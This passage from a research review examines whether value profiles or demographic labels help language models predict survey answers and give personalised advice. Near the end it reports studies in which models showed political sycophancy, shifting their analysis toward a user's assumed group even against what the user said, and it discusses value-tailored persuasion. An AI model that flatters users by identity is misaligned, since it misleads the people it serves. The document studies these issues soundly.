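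In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, adding demographics to value statements significantly helped GPT-4o mini but not the larger GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that weaker models have trouble interpreting detailed statements and can use a plain label more easily.

### Are the questions too similar?

Most of these studies predict some answers to a questionnaire from other answers to the same questionnaire, so they can be criticised as circular. If a respondent's profile includes daily prayer and belief in heaven, a model can predict that she believes in God without any insight into her values. High accuracy may partly reflect overlap between the questions. Demographic questions overlap less with the rest of the survey, so a comparison with demographic labels would favour value statements.

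Jiang and colleagues' main test is open to this objection. They held back only 39 questions at a time, so a profile of 200 statements included nearly all the others, many of them on the same topics as the held-back questions. The statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religion from 37% to 73%, which accounts for almost a third of the gain across all 13 topics. Accuracy on trust rose from 54% to 72%. The statements made almost no difference on economic values, happiness, and science and technology.

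The researchers also tried profiles with statements from only one topic.

| Topic of the predicted answers | Statements on the same topic | Statements on one other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 76% | 33–65% |
| Social trust | 73% | 51–60% |
| Security | 79% | 47–66% |
| Migration | 49% | 24–44% |
| Economic values | 47% | 48–57% |

On most of these topics, statements about the same topic were far more useful than statements about any other. Some connections do cross topics. For example, ethical views predicted religious answers with 64% accuracy, as one would expect if a more general outlook lay behind both. But much of the benefit of value statements seems to come from answers closely related to the question, such as the past answers about guns in Hwang and colleagues' study.

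Hiding a whole topic, as *ExpertIVS* does, is the best safeguard among these studies.

| Topic | Answers summarized in the profile | Topic hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 98.9% | 47.3% |
| Migration | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| Religious values | 98.1% | 68.0% |
| Security | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| *All 13 topics* | *90.8%* | *57.4%* |

The 90.8% mostly shows that a model can repeat what a summary says. The 57.4% is a better estimate of how well values on some subjects predict opinions on others, though it is inflated because the scoring accepts any answer in the right part of a scale. Narratives still did better here than the 52.1% for Jiang and colleagues' separate statements, so a coherent summary may help a model connect one topic with another.

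Kang and colleagues' opinion test is also reasonably protected against circularity, because the profile comes from Schwartz's questionnaire and the questions about trust, politics and democracy come from other parts of the survey. Their test of everyday behaviour, however, is circular. They asked a model whether it would act as described in 500 scenarios, and took the group's own value scores as the correct rate of agreement without checking what people in the group actually did.

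Abels and colleagues only partly separated the persona questions from the test questions. None of the 35 test questions was among the ten used for the personas, but some were closely related to them. The ten included the importance of God and whether homosexuality is justifiable, and the test questions included the importance of religion and whether divorce is justifiable. Value personas beat country names on most of the test questions, so the overlap can't explain the whole result. *VALUEFLOW* holds back 95% of its data, but a profile and a test question can still cover the same subject.

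Researchers can also describe a persona using one questionnaire and test the model with another, so that it can't repeat a sentence it has just read. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) told models to answer Schwartz's questionnaire as a person who gives importance to, for example, "obeying all rules and laws", a phrase from a different values scale. With these prompts, the relationships between values resembled those in human data more closely than with demographic prompts. However, both questionnaires measure the same values. The personas were also invented, so there were no individual answers to predict.

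The studies with the best protection against overlap between profile and test questions don't compare values with labels. Kang and colleagues had no demographic condition, and *ExpertIVS* removed demographics from its profiles but did not test demographics alone. Jiang and colleagues and Abels and colleagues compared the two, but with overlapping questions. Repeating Jiang and colleagues' training experiment with whole topics hidden from the profiles would show how much of the advantage of value statements over demographics remains when the profile contains nothing on the topic of the test question.

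## When models lean too heavily on stated values

Someone who says that caring for nature matters to her probably worries about the climate more than her neighbours do, but a language model given her statement can easily treat this as certain. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measures how often something like this happens.

The study sampled 500 respondents at random from each of the 28 countries in the European Social Survey's eleventh round. A 31-line profile of each of these 14,000 people gave their country, nine other facts such as age, education, health and how well they managed on their income, and their answers to the 21 items of Schwartz's values questionnaire ("Caring for nature and the environment: Like me"). It did not mention party or ideology. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as that person, on subjects such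 as trust, immigration, income differences, climate and religion. Each question went to the model separately, so one answer could not influence the next.

Florès founded FlashInsight, which sells synthetic survey samples, and Suchecki works for a consulting and technology company, but their results do not make such products look good.

### How tightly the profile fixes the answers

Suchecki and Florès used the same kind of regression to predict people's answers and each model's answers from the 31 facts. The facts explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

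The figures for the models are less damning than they look. A model that always gave the best guess from the profile would have answers that the profile explained completely. But those answers would also vary much less than people's do. The researchers therefore calculated a second measure:

profile-driven variation = share of variance explained × (variance of the answers / variance of people's answers)

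A perfect guesser would score about 0.19, the same as people. Gemini scored 0.62 and GPT-5-mini 0.47, so differences between profiles produced 3.2 and 2.4 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the same over-determination with demographic labels, but these profiles consist mostly of values. On whether children should learn obedience, Gemini scored 1.22, so the profile alone produced more variation in its answers than real people show for all reasons combined.

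Having to pick a single option can exaggerate differences, as it did between the age groups in Dolores's town, but that probably doesn't fully explain the differences here. The question about whether most people can be trusted has eleven options, which leaves plenty of room for moderate answers, yet Gemini scored 1.21 on it, compared with 0.17 for people.

The models' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they were simulating (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini). The regression reached 0.44 with the same 31 facts, though it was also trained on other people's answers to the same questions. The models also made errors that correlation does not measure. For example, GPT-5-mini described 89% of its personas as "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of real respondents.

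### The value closest to the question

Suchecki and Florès used a Shapley decomposition to find out which facts were responsible. It adds the 31 facts to the regression one at a time in random order, records how much each improves the prediction, and repeats this with many other orders. A fact's contribution is its average improvement. Averaging matters because facts overlap. For example, age and main activity can both reveal that someone is retired, and with only one order, whichever was added first would get all the credit.

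| Share of the predictable part | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Demographics and circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

One question is about how much personal responsibility people feel to try to reduce climate change. Caring for nature explains about 5% of the variance in people's answers, and country explains 7%. In the models' answers, caring for nature produced variation equal to 25% of the total human variance for Gemini and 40% for GPT-5-mini. If Dolores said that caring for nature was very much like her, GPT-5-mini would probably answer that she feels this responsibility. The real Dolores might recycle carefully and still think that reducing climate change is up to the power companies.

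The same thing happened on other subjects when a value was worded like the question. Belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, compared with 14% for people. On the question of whether people feel able to take part in politics, which no value closely matches, years of education mattered most in both models.

The layout of the prompt may have led models to rely too heavily on stated values. Values took up 21 of the 31 lines and always came directly before the question. Country took up one line, and the questions referred to "your country" without naming it. Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order, and a different layout might give values less weight.

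Their human data also allow a comparison that most studies of values surveys can't make, because the values and the opinions come from different parts of the questionnaire. Values explain 7.2% of the variance in people's opinions, country explains 6.0%, and the other demographics and circumstances explain 5.9%. So values are the most informative of the three, but only slightly, even with 21 value items. Value statements had a much larger advantage in Jiang and colleagues' training experiment, but many of those statements were about the topic of the question.

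### Removing the strongest clues

A decomposition shows which facts correlate with a model's answers, but not whether the answers would change without them. To test this, Suchecki and Florès took 1,000 of the profiles and removed the three facts that had contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers on each question. For climate responsibility, these were caring for nature, helping others and understanding different people.

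Without those facts, 74% of the climate answers changed. Some of that is chance, since GPT-5-mini gave a different answer 38% of the time when the researchers repeated the same prompt. But the variation due to the profiles also fell from 0.59 to 0.25, so the model had been relying on those facts. Belief in equal treatment then became the most influential fact, although country is the best predictor of what people say.

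Deleting the three facts cut the profile-driven variation across all 15 questions by about half, from 0.43 to 0.23. The remaining 28 facts had accounted for only 0.18 when the full profile was in the prompt, so GPT-5-mini made up a little of the loss by relying on them more. Replacing the three facts with "not recorded" had nearly the same effect, which rules out the shorter prompt as the main cause.

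The answers also became more uniform, with the most common option's share rising from 45% to 55%. Suchecki and Florès interpret this as the model failing to represent its own ignorance, which seems too harsh. A good guesser with less information should also give the typical answer more often, and the prompt allowed only one option, with no way to express doubt. Still, a researcher who reads only the answers cannot tell whether the profile contained anything relevant to the question.

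### Noise in people's own answers

A single survey answer is a noisy measure of what someone thinks. Dolores might rate her trust in other people at 6 today and 7 next week, and a model couldn't predict the change from any profile of her. This noise makes people look less predictable than they are.

Suchecki and Florès did not have repeated answers from the same people, so they made calculations with different assumed amounts of noise. If noise made up 30% of the variance in people's answers, the profile would explain 27% of the rest. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is 88% after correcting for the model's own inconsistency. On a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers for the two figures to match. Correcting for 30% noise would also raise the correlations for individual predictions only slightly, from 0.26 and 0.28 to about 0.31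 and 0.33.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly does not restore the missing differences between people. The variance across GPT-5-mini's repeated answers to the same prompt was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the profile leaves unexplained.

### Do richer profiles restore the individual?

Thirty-one facts may simply be too few. Two studies used much fuller profiles, and at first sight they reach opposite conclusions.

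In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and other questionnaires, and answered them again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 150 of the survey's questions as each participant, without seeing that person's answer to the question.

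| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no model | 59.3% | 75% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| *The same people two weeks later* | *79.5%* | *100%* |

The last column shows normalised accuracy, which is the share of exact matches divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. An earlier version of the study reported 85% on this measure. Normalising is reasonable, since a model shouldn't be expected to match people's answers more often than they match their own, but it makes weak predictions look strong. Guessing the most common answer for everyone already scores 75%, and demographics add only one point.

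The fullest profile closed about 65% of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency, a large improvement. But a few sentences in a person's own words may not be enough. Participants' one-paragraph descriptions of their background and personality predicted their answers no better than demographics did, although they were not asked specifically about their values.

Fuller profiles also reduced over-determination but did not remove it. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the simulated answers based on demographics, and 0.38 in those based on interviews and surveys. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth owns shares in it.

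Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

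| What the model received | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic and political facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Closeness is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and random answers score 0.629. Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 facts did not significantly change closeness. On average, the twins given both the facts and the answers were 13% of the scale away from the twins given only the facts, and 25% away from the people themselves.

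The correlation did improve. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. From demographics alone, the model might answer 3 for both. With the full profile, it might answer 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the two people are now in the right order.

### Why the two studies look so different

Part of the difference comes from how researchers calculate a correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier version of Park's study calculated it across questions for each person, while they calculated it across people for each question.

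Suppose Dolores rates clean tap water, the hospital bus and a new golf course at 10, 8 and 1, and her neighbour rates them at 9, 6 and 3. A model that answers 9, 7 and 2 for both women has a correlation above 0.95 with each of them across the three questions. It has only learned that people care more about water than golf, and its answers don't distinguish the two women on any question. Correlations across people, computed separately for each question, would reveal this failure.

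But the method of calculation can't explain the whole gap between Park's and Peng's results. Park and colleagues now also report a correlation of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers, using a formula designed for such answers. This formula tends to give somewhat higher values than an ordinary correlation, but 0.64 is still far above Peng's 0.20.

The relevance of the profile to the questions probably explains much of the rest. Park's interviews covered religion, family, work and politics, as the General Social Survey does. Even after the researchers removed 27 questions that duplicated something in the interview, the interviews directly answered about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and reasoning puzzles.

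Park's data support this explanation. The same participants played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two-hour interviews about their lives did not help predict their choices. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 for a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone.

The two studies also used different models, but that seems less important. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232. The General Social Survey may also appear in the models' training text, whereas many of Peng's questions were new. Prior exposure could raise all the scores on the survey, but it doesn't explain why interviews helped so much more than demographics on the same questions.

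### Values drawn at random

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, published in November 2026, aims only to make the simulated population realistic, not to match individuals. Its method starts with a real respondent's demographics, party and ideology, then adds randomly drawn details: how closely the person follows politics, how important each of six values is to them, and on which issues they differ from people with similar politics. One persona was a strong Democrat who rarely followed politics, cared little about safety and was "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than other Democrats like him. The researchers also adjust the answers to match known totals for each party.

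The new personas are meant to keep opinions on unrelated issues from being too strongly correlated. In simulations based on ordinary profiles, these correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among people. Raising the temperature or adding a life story weakened them, but mainly by making each persona inconsistent. When a survey asked people the same questions ten days apart, 8% of their answers switched sides. With the open model Qwen, 15% to 18% of answers switched sides for the main alternatives, compared with 7% for the new personas.

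The random values themselves contributed little. The table shows the error in the correlations between opinions. On this measure, two samples of real people differ by 1.10.

| Version of the method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.68 | 1.84 |
| Without value priorities | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Without departures on particular issues | 1.85 | 2.36 |

Removing the values made the result slightly worse for one model and slightly better for the other. The statements about particular issues had a much larger effect. One plausible reason is that a model can apply a broad value to many questions at once, whereas a stated exception limits how far it can generalize from the person's party.

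None of this helps with predictions about a particular person. If the method started from Dolores's demographics, it would assign her values she doesn't hold.

### Learning how much a value is worth

These studies weaken the case for simply adding value statements to a prompt. A value is better evidence about a person than most demographic labels, but an untrained model can still exaggerate what follows from it. The result is a new kind of stereotype, in which everyone who cares about nature worries about the climate and everyone who respects rules wants obedient children. This kind of stereotype may be harder to notice than one about age or race because the person did state the value.

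Training on people's actual answers appears to help. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict. With interviews and surveys as input, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, and the spread of its answers and the links between them moved closer to those of real people. A version fine-tuned with only demographics reached 62.2%. Sorensen and colleagues' trained decoders also gave realistic probabilities when given value profiles. A model can learn from real answers that caring for nature explains only about a twentieth of the disagreement over climate responsibility. GPT-5-mini evidently did not infer this from the profile.

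## Advice adapted to a person's values

Unlike a prediction, advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers first have to decide what would make it better. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) measured whether advice gives the most weight to what the user values most, rather than whether it predicts the user's decision.

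The value profiles came from 959 Americans who completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 values. A positive score means a value matters more to that person than their values do on average. The researchers then picked 152 people whose profiles differed as much as possible, so the results describe a deliberately varied group rather than typical Americans.

Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each a first-person request for advice in which two values conflict. In one, the user has won a six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors, with no boss and no set schedule. But the user also organizes medication deliveries for three older neighbours and helps a sister who has newborn twins.

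### Picking two values for each question

Most of a 19-value profile has no bearing on any one question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore had a model label each value's relevance to the dilemma as 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiplied this by the value's importance to the user:

score = importance to the user × relevance to the question

The advice is based on the two values with the highest scores. The example below applies this rule to the residency dilemma for two people. Both sets of scores are invented, but the first person's priorities follow those of a real profile in the study. The second person is Dolores, imagined facing the same choice.

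| Value | Relevance | Importance to first user | Score | Importance to Dolores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of action | 1 | 1.2 | **1.2** | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Achievement | 0.5 | 1.5 | **0.75** | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Dependability | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | **1.1** |
| Caring | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.9** |
| Wealth | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The first user cares a lot about wealth, but the prompt leaves it out because the dilemma isn't about money. The model would prioritize freedom and achievement when advising this user, and dependability and caring when advising Dolores. The prompt also includes up to two relevant values that the user rates below average, with an instruction to give them lower priority. For Dolores, these are freedom and achievement.

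A second model (GPT-4o-mini) rated how strongly the advice expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The advice's score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own value scores, counting only the relevant values. A score of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are reversed. Suppose advice to stay at home expresses caring most, then dependability, freedom and achievement. This is the reverse of the first user's order, so the advice scores −1. For Dolores, only the top two values are swapped, so the same advice scores 0.8.

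### How well the advice matched

Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the main test on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated it on Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For each value, they also trained a small adapter (an add-on to the model) on pairs of replies, one that expressed the value and one that didn't. They tested Gemini with prompts only, because outside researchers can't access its internals.

| What shaped the advice | Llama | Qwen | Gemini | Logical quality (Llama, 1–5) |
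|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 0.593 | not tested | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference, although they included political affiliation, the most useful label for predicting votes. In the residency dilemma, Llama's advice to the first user was to stay at home, both with no profile and with demographics, but it changed to taking the residency with any form of value profile.

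Selecting values worked better than supplying all 19, and the benefit seems to come from telling the model both what the user would put first and what they would give up for it. Without the instruction about lower-priority values, Llama's score fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of responses, about the same as with all 19 values, so picking the top two may not have helped on its own.

Another model judged the logic of the advice and found the better-matched advice less well argued. It rated replies produced with selected values and adapters 0.59 points lower than replies produced with no profile. In a separate study, 52 people rated a sample of the replies, and the adapters lowered the rating by only 0.22 points, from 4.10 to 3.88. The human raters agreed very little with one another, though, so neither of these two ratings is precise.

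### Users who prize power or achievement

The match was worst for users whose top value was dominance, wealth or achievement. With selected values and adapters, Llama scored 0.41 for people who put dominance first and 0.61 for those who put protecting nature first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say models are hardest to steer towards such self-interested values, probably because these values conflict with the models' cautious, helpful defaults.

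Their own figures suggest a slightly different explanation. With no profile, the match scores were −0.04 for people who value dominance and 0.24 for people who value nature. Personalization raised these scores by 0.45 and 0.37, so the model adapted at least as much to people who value dominance, but started from a lower score. Achievement fits the researchers' description better, since its score rose by only 0.32.

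Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge also marked advice down for the user's values rather than for its reasoning. It rated the logic of Llama's advice at 3.68 when both selected values were self-focused and 3.86 when both were socially focused, even though only the prompt had changed.

### Is this better advice?

This study scores advice by how well it matches the value profile. That favours any method that shows the model the profile, and demographics could do well only if the model could infer a person's values from them. The comparison shows that these models can infer little about someone's priorities from age, sex, ethnicity and party, but not that advice based on demographics is worse for the user.

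The measure also favours the selected-values prompt over the full profile. The researchers scored only the values that their labelling model marked as relevant, and the selected-values prompt uses the same labels to tell the model which of those values to emphasize and which to play down.

Human readers noticed a much smaller change than the correlations suggest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly replies expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Selecting values raised the ratings of those values by 0.19 points, from 4.44 to 4.62 after rounding, and barely changed the ratings of the others. The effect is real, but many users might not notice it. The readers did not rate the values in replies written with adapters, where the effect may be larger.

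The dilemmas were synthetic, and the adapters were trained on other dilemmas from the same collection, with the same pairs of values in conflict. Real requests are often less balanced. The researchers used a model to search 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a conflict of values. They consider this count conservative because conflicts can also emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of tasks.

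The instructions also required a clear recommendation in two to four sentences, so the model could not ask the user whether anyone could take over the deliveries, as a good adviser might.

Most importantly, nobody asked the users whether the advice served them better. Dolores may value dependability so highly that she never does anything for herself, and advice that reflects her priorities could then be bad for her. There is some reason to doubt that such advice is more helpful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that people seeking relationship advice did not consider a chatbot more useful when it had a detailed profile of them, though that profile covered much more than values.

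### Deciding what is relevant before answering

Other research supports choosing the relevant values in a separate step before writing the reply. In *EVALUESTEER*, models had to pick the reply that suited a user's values and preferred style. The best models were right less than 75% of the time when given the full profile and over 99% of the time when given only the relevant parts. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged correctly with those parts. Even so, the first figure shows that models have trouble finding the relevant facts in a long profile.

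Language models can also recognize that a preference is irrelevant and apply it anyway. Suppose Dolores has told her chatbot "No sermons", and then asks it to draft a reading for a church service, where that preference shouldn't apply. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tested cases like this. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the irrelevant preferences when it only had to judge them. When it had to write the reply, it used them heavily, averaging 9.4 out of 10 on a score of how much they showed in the text.

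Asking for a decision and then a reply in the same prompt reduced that score to 1.8, but the reply also reflected fewer of the preferences that did apply. In a smaller model, Ministral-3-8B, the share of irrelevant preferences correctly rejected fell from 84% to 19% once the prompt also asked for a reply. Jang and colleagues found that the models could still largely distinguish relevant preferences from irrelevant ones, but that having to write a reply biased them towards using every preference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method should be less prone to this bias because it judges relevance in a separate step.

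### Persuasion

Advice that appeals to someone's values may also be more persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a company or campaign could use the same profile to influence a person rather than help them. They don't think a change to the method can prevent this, and they suggest telling users when a reply has been tailored to their values.

There is some evidence for the concern. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any commenter who changes their mind. Commenters succeeded more often when the values they expressed over the whole conversation were closer to the poster's. How closely their values matched in the opening exchange made no significant difference. This could mean that good persuaders adapt to the other person's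 values, or that people start to express the values behind an argument as it persuades them.

Experiments have found much smaller effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the political opinions of almost 77,000 British adults. Personalizing the arguments added 0.43 percentage points to the average change in opinion, while telling the models to provide plenty of information added 2.29. Telling them to appeal to the person's moral values changed opinions less than telling them only to "Be as persuasive as you can".

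That result is reassuring, but the models received people's initial opinions, reasons and demographics, not a measured value profile. An accurate profile might work better, and an inaccurate one could backfire. In the two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, and correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one experiment.

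### Describing the user or assigning a role

Much of the evidence on demographic labels comes from role-play prompts, whereas an adviser only needs to know about the user. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the distinction matters, using 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of country and language. Their prompts used three wordings:

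- "I am from Egypt."
- "Answer as if you are from Egypt."
- "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

The first number in each cell below is how far the answer moved from the model's usual answer in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is how much closer it came to the real answers from that country.

| Model | User's country | Role | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
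| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

In all four models, mentioning the user's country changed the answers least and requesting a prediction changed them most. Much of the change in the first column may come from the language of the question, since translation alone moved answers by 0.105 to 0.137. Mentioning the country therefore had a fairly small effect of its own.

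That seems right for an adviser, since an Egyptian who asks a chatbot whether hard work brings success hasn't asked what most Egyptians think. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on how much a model should adapt in this case, but their results mean that tests using role-play prompts may overstate how much a model stereotypes when the same label describes the user.

### When the user's politics changes the answer

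Political labels can have a large effect even when they describe the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on news about 450 policy questions. Some prompts included a short description of the user's political group, some an opinion, and some both. A panel of three models, including two of the 13 tested, scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

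All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved by up to 9 points. The models most affected by group labels tended to be the least affected by stated opinions, so a test of one kind of flattery can miss the other.

The models sometimes followed the label instead of what the user had said. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right. Liu and colleagues saw models make a similar mistake when writing in the voice of a liberal or conservative with an atypical view, but here the mistake is about the user the model is supposed to be helping.

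The prompts probably encouraged this, because they presented the description as the background of the user who would receive the analysis. The three judges also agreed less when a prompt contained both a label and an opinion, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But users may find this bias hard to spot, because replies based on a label alone were less often openly one-sided than replies to a stated opinion.

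Giving each of the five tested models a political role of its own changed its starting position but hardly affected how far the user's label or opinion moved its answer.

### Sex and social status

Small models can also change practical advice according to the user's apparent sex or status. In informal experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, strengthening the model's internal representation of a user as having high social status raised its salary recommendations by 141%. The models recommended higher salaries to men and were less encouraging to a woman who asked whether to apply for a job.

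Similar tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 found much less of this. One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Gemini estimated that the first earned at least $800,000 a year and the second about $85,000, but it suggested nearly the same salary to both, $147,500 and $145,000. The name a user signed also made little difference to the responses to requests for budgeting help or medical advice.

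The models' impressions of the user had more influence on matters of taste. They recommended more romance novels when a request for a book was cheerful and included emojis than when it was blunt, and they described the cheerful writer as probably a woman. The emojis may have suggested a lighter book regardless of the writer's sex.

The gap between small and frontier models may be narrower than these results suggest. The experimenter altered the small models' internal impressions directly, which can have a stronger effect than anything a user would type, but could only give the frontier models text. An explicit label also had more effect than a hint. The frontier models adapted their advice when a user wrote "I am a woman", but not when the same request ended with a woman's name.
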